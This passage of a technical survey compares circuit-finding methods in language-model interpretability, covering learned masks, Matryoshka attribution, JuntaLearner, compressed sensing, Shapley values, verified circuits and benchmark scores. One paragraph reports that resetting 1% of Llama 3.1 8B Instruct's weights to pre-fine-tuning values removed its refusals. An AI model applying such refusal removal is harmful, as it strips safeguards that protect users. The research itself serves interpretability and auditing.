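The first two rows favour Haider and colleagues' method because they count a head as removed by Edge Pruning only if it has lost its connections. The smaller circuit also reproduces the model's full output less closely, as the larger distance shows. But the method can run on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB graphics processor.

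Learned masks avoid the additivity assumption, but they do assume that a small sufficient circuit exists and that training can find it, and the size penalty favors dropping backups. Haider and colleagues' method also still makes coarse decisions, since switching off a block switches off everything inside it. Their IOI circuit has no attention in layers 6, 8 and 11. Wang and colleagues' circuit has six heads in those layers, including S-inhibition head 8.6, which had the largest noising effect of any head in the comparison described earlier. Different prompts may explain part of the difference, and other S-inhibition heads may be sufficient without 8.6. Still, the result shows that a joint search can produce an accurate circuit that omits one of the best-supported heads in the literature.

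In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replace the size penalty with a random budget. At each training step they draw a number k, keep roughly the k highest-scoring components, patch the rest, and adjust the scores to preserve the behaviour. One training run then ranks all the components, and the top of the ranking gives a circuit of any size. This assumes that good small circuits sit inside good larger ones, which needn't be true. Suppose two heads contribute 10 together but nothing separately, and a third contributes 1 alone. The third is the best single head but isn't in the best pair, so no single ranking can give the best circuit at both sizes.

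Their method can also learn from ratings of what the model writes. Arora and colleagues trained it on ratings of whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had refused a request, with the model's weights as the components. Resetting 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning removed refusals and preserved the model's other capabilities. An auditor could do this without finding a gate head, but would need the earlier version of the model.

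### Sets that shrink during training

JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra*, is closer to a coarse-to-fine search. It patches sets of heads drawn from all over the model, makes heads from damaging sets more likely to be drawn again, and gradually shrinks the sets, from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 on GPT-2 small. Since the sets keep changing, a head isn't always grouped with the others in its layer, and a poor early result doesn't exclude it for good. The method relies on training to find the useful sets among those it draws.

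Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with other rankings on fifteen combinations of model and task. In this table, the maximum is 1 and small circuits count for more:

| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head noising, signed scores | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Single-head noising, absolute scores | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
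| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

On average, accounting for interactions barely improved on testing heads one at a time. This favors simple searches, but the scores mostly measure whether a search finds heads with strong effects, and could stay high when it misses a few backups. Signed ranking beats absolute ranking here because removing a head that opposes the answer helps the model. Including such a head therefore lowers the kill score, even though a complete list would include it.

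JuntaLearner saves time only on large models. On Llama 3.1 8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while testing every head took 97. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than testing every head.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tried to block self-repair by holding some later components at their clean values. In GPT-2 small, this raised the name movers' score as a group from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60. Blocking self-repair this way makes the normal mechanism easier to see and the backups harder to find, so it serves a different purpose from conditional co-ablation. Holding every eligible later head fixed made JuntaLearner's results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama, and improved only the net score on Qwen3.

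### Random ablations decoded by compressed sensing

Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from few measurements when most of its values are zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* applies it by ablating random sets of heads and fitting the additive model described earlier, with a penalty that pushes most effects to zero. The best version ablates every head about equally often.

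The full greedy search ablates each head in turn, removes the one whose loss does the most damage, and tests the remaining heads again, until it has chosen five. The one-pass version tests each head once and takes the five most damaging. The table shows how many percentage points each capability lost when the researchers ablated the five chosen heads.

| Capability | Full greedy search (5,120 evaluations) | One pass (1,024) | Compressed sensing (100 or 200) |
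|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

Retesting the remaining heads after each removal found a more damaging set every time, by almost 28 points for swearing. Some heads evidently matter more once others are gone. Compressed sensing came close to the full search on swearing with a twenty-fifth of the computation, but did worst of the three methods on rhyming. Over three random seeds on Llama 3.1 8B, its average loss was 40.6 points for mathematics and only 18.3 for rhyming.

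The method assumes that only a few heads in the whole model matter, not that they are clustered by layer, so it can find them in any layer. The number of measurements it needs grows roughly as k log(N/k) for k important heads out of N. A behaviour that depends on 100 heads out of 1,024 would therefore need almost nine times as many measurements as one that depends on five, so the method would be a poor fit for a mechanism like Phi-4's minus sign.

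The additive fit treats interactions as noise, but it can still detect some backups because it tests each head while others are ablated. In the five-layer example, the redundant heads in layers C and D are jointly worth 3. If each test ablates each head with probability p, the fit gives each of these heads an average effect of 3p, which is 1.5 when p is 50% and 0.15 when p is 5%. Ablating larger random sets makes backups easier to detect but, like mirror runs, takes a real model further from normal operation.

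### Shapley values and sparse interactions

The Shapley value, from game theory, handles interactions more systematically. If components are added to an empty circuit one at a time, a component's Shapley value is the change in performance when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. In the five-layer example, the heads in layer A get +2 and −2, the four redundant heads get 1.5 each, and the head in E gets 1. These values add up to 7, and no head that matters gets zero.

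The values don't show why a head matters, since a head worth 1.5 alone gets the same score as one member of a redundant pair worth 3. They also give every order equal weight, including those in which most of the model is missing. If the components are whole layers, layer A gets zero again.

Computing exact values requires testing every subset, so in practice researchers sample. One random order of GPT-2 small's heads takes about 144 runs. A hundred orders take 14,400, which is more than testing every pair would take. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried a similar sampler, which compares random sets that contain a head with sets of the same size that don't. They used it only on their smaller models because of the compute it requires.

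Methods such as ProxySPEX also estimate interactions. They replace additivity with the weaker assumption that only a few interactions are large. This can require far fewer evaluations than testing every combination, but *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that the original ProxySPEX experiments still used 5,000 for each group of three layers. Searching three layers at a time also can't find a backup far from the component it replaces.

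### Circuits with guarantees

All of these methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead use formal verification, which covers a whole range of them. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network, then use a verification program to check whether any input in the range makes the outputs of the two differ by more than a set tolerance.

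On four image-recognition tasks, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling held up over the whole range of inputs. The verified circuits all held up, because the method guarantees it, and were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, verification raised the average size from 16 to 19 components and the average time from a quarter of a second to about 50 minutes. Proving that a circuit also withstood a range of replacement values took up to 90 minutes. The components were neurons or image filters, and the average circuit had at most 66 of them. Hadad and colleagues say that verification can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so it remains a goal for language models.

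Their work includes an idea that applies here, the *blocking set*, which is a group of components of which every faithful circuit must contain at least one. In the five-layer example, the two heads in layer B form a blocking set, and so do the heads in C and D. Blocking sets give a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. For someone looking for backups, a list of them may be more useful than the circuit, since every set with two or more members indicates redundancy. However, compiling the list means testing pairs and triples again, and the theory requires a monotone criterion, but opposing components in a circuit can break monotonicity.

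### Do different circuits mean that a search has failed?

Two searches for the same behaviour often return different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a task in which a model is given five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. They varied how common the words were and ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

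In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits found under the same condition. But across the models, a circuit found on one sample had 99% to 102% of its usual accuracy on another. Connections found under only one condition improved accuracy under the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as under their own. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different views of one mechanism. When they trained small transformers to follow two rules that use different components, the same tests detected the difference.

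This is evidence against treating every new circuit as a separate mechanism, but it doesn't show that one circuit is enough for every purpose. Ablating any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%, so no complete copy of the mechanism survived outside it. The variation seems to come from interchangeable routes around a shared core. A researcher who wants to explain the behaviour can keep the connections found in most runs, but it makes more sense to treat the others as possible backups when trying to disable the behaviour or predict how it will respond to damage.

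Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two attribution methods on ten tasks in which a 7-billion and a 12-billion-parameter model grade text. The two methods' top 200 connections overlapped by 42%, far more than expected by chance. The paper describes the partial overlap as consistent with redundancy, but errors in either method would also lower the overlap. Exchanging the circuits and ablating each in turn could help distinguish between the two explanations.

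### Which methods lead the benchmark?

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares circuit-finding methods on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Attribution and mask-learning methods did best in the original comparison. Each method produces circuits of increasing size, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against size. One score, CPR, is the area under this curve. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so a low CMD means that the circuits behave like the full model.

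Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the next round of entries. These are some of the CPR scores:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid of gradient scores and Edge Pruning | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

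EAP-IG, a gradient estimate, did better than exact measurement of single connections in two of the three cases. This may be because EAP-IG averages over partly corrupted inputs, so its scores partly reflect what a connection does when others have also changed. Another entry, which discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, did especially well on CMD. Discarding them makes a circuit behave more like the model on average, but it could also remove components that help on some prompts and do harm on others.

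In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka attribution led the official ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The size of that lead reflects how CPR is calculated more than how complete the circuits are. A circuit that matches the model exactly has a faithfulness of 1, so an average of 5.6 means these circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Leaving out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer is one way to produce this result. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR is unbounded and gives too much weight to large circuits, and they propose another measure based on accuracy.

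Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the released Matryoshka circuits with JuntaLearner's on twelve model-task pairs. Matryoshka did better on CPR. JuntaLearner's circuits were closer to the full model, scoring 9.1 to Matryoshka's 1.0 on 1 − CMD summed over the twelve pairs. JuntaLearner also did better on the kill and net metrics.

The ranking can change again with circuit size. In the four larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. Neither CPR nor CMD ablates the circuit itself, so a method that finds only one member of every redundant pair can get a perfect CMD score.

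### An order of work on a small budget

For attention heads, the layer step saves less than it seems to. The search described at the start took 138 runs per prompt pair on GPT-2 small. Testing all 144 heads at all positions together, and then six of them at each of 15 positions, takes 234. For the model with 80 layers of 64 heads, the count rises from 6,272 to 11,120. Less than twice the cost removes the risk of discarding a head with its layer. With that change, a reasonable order for GPT-2 small would be:

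1. Noise each head in turn, then denoise each in turn, using the logit difference. Keep large effects of either sign. This takes 288 runs, and a second kind of corrupted prompt doubles it.
2. Ablate each layer, then all of them together, and compare the results with the sums of the separate effects (13 runs). If a layer doesn't match, test its heads in pairs, which takes 66 runs for 12 heads.
3. Test the heads that passed at each position (90 runs for six heads).
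4. Ablate those heads together. If much of the behaviour survives, leave them ablated and test the other 138 heads again (139 runs in all). Repeat until a sweep finds nothing new.
5. Run the circuit alone, restoring only the selected connections. Compare it with 20 random sets from the same layers, both run alone and ablated (41 runs).
6. Apply 50 random knockouts to the circuit and the full model, and look at the largest gaps as well as the average (100 runs).

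With one repeat sweep and no pair tests, this takes 671 runs per prompt pair, less than a third of the 2,160 needed to test every head at every position. If even one sweep of the heads takes too much compute, the researcher can use gradients to estimate the effect of every head, then run exact tests on those with the highest estimates and on a sample from the layers that look unimportant. MLP neurons need the same treatment because there are too many for exact sweeps. If the behaviour survives step 4 and a new sweep still finds nothing, the rest of the mechanism is probably spread out, redundant among heads that nobody has found, or outside the attention heads. A few hundred random group ablations or a learned mask would then be a better use of the remaining compute than a lower threshold.
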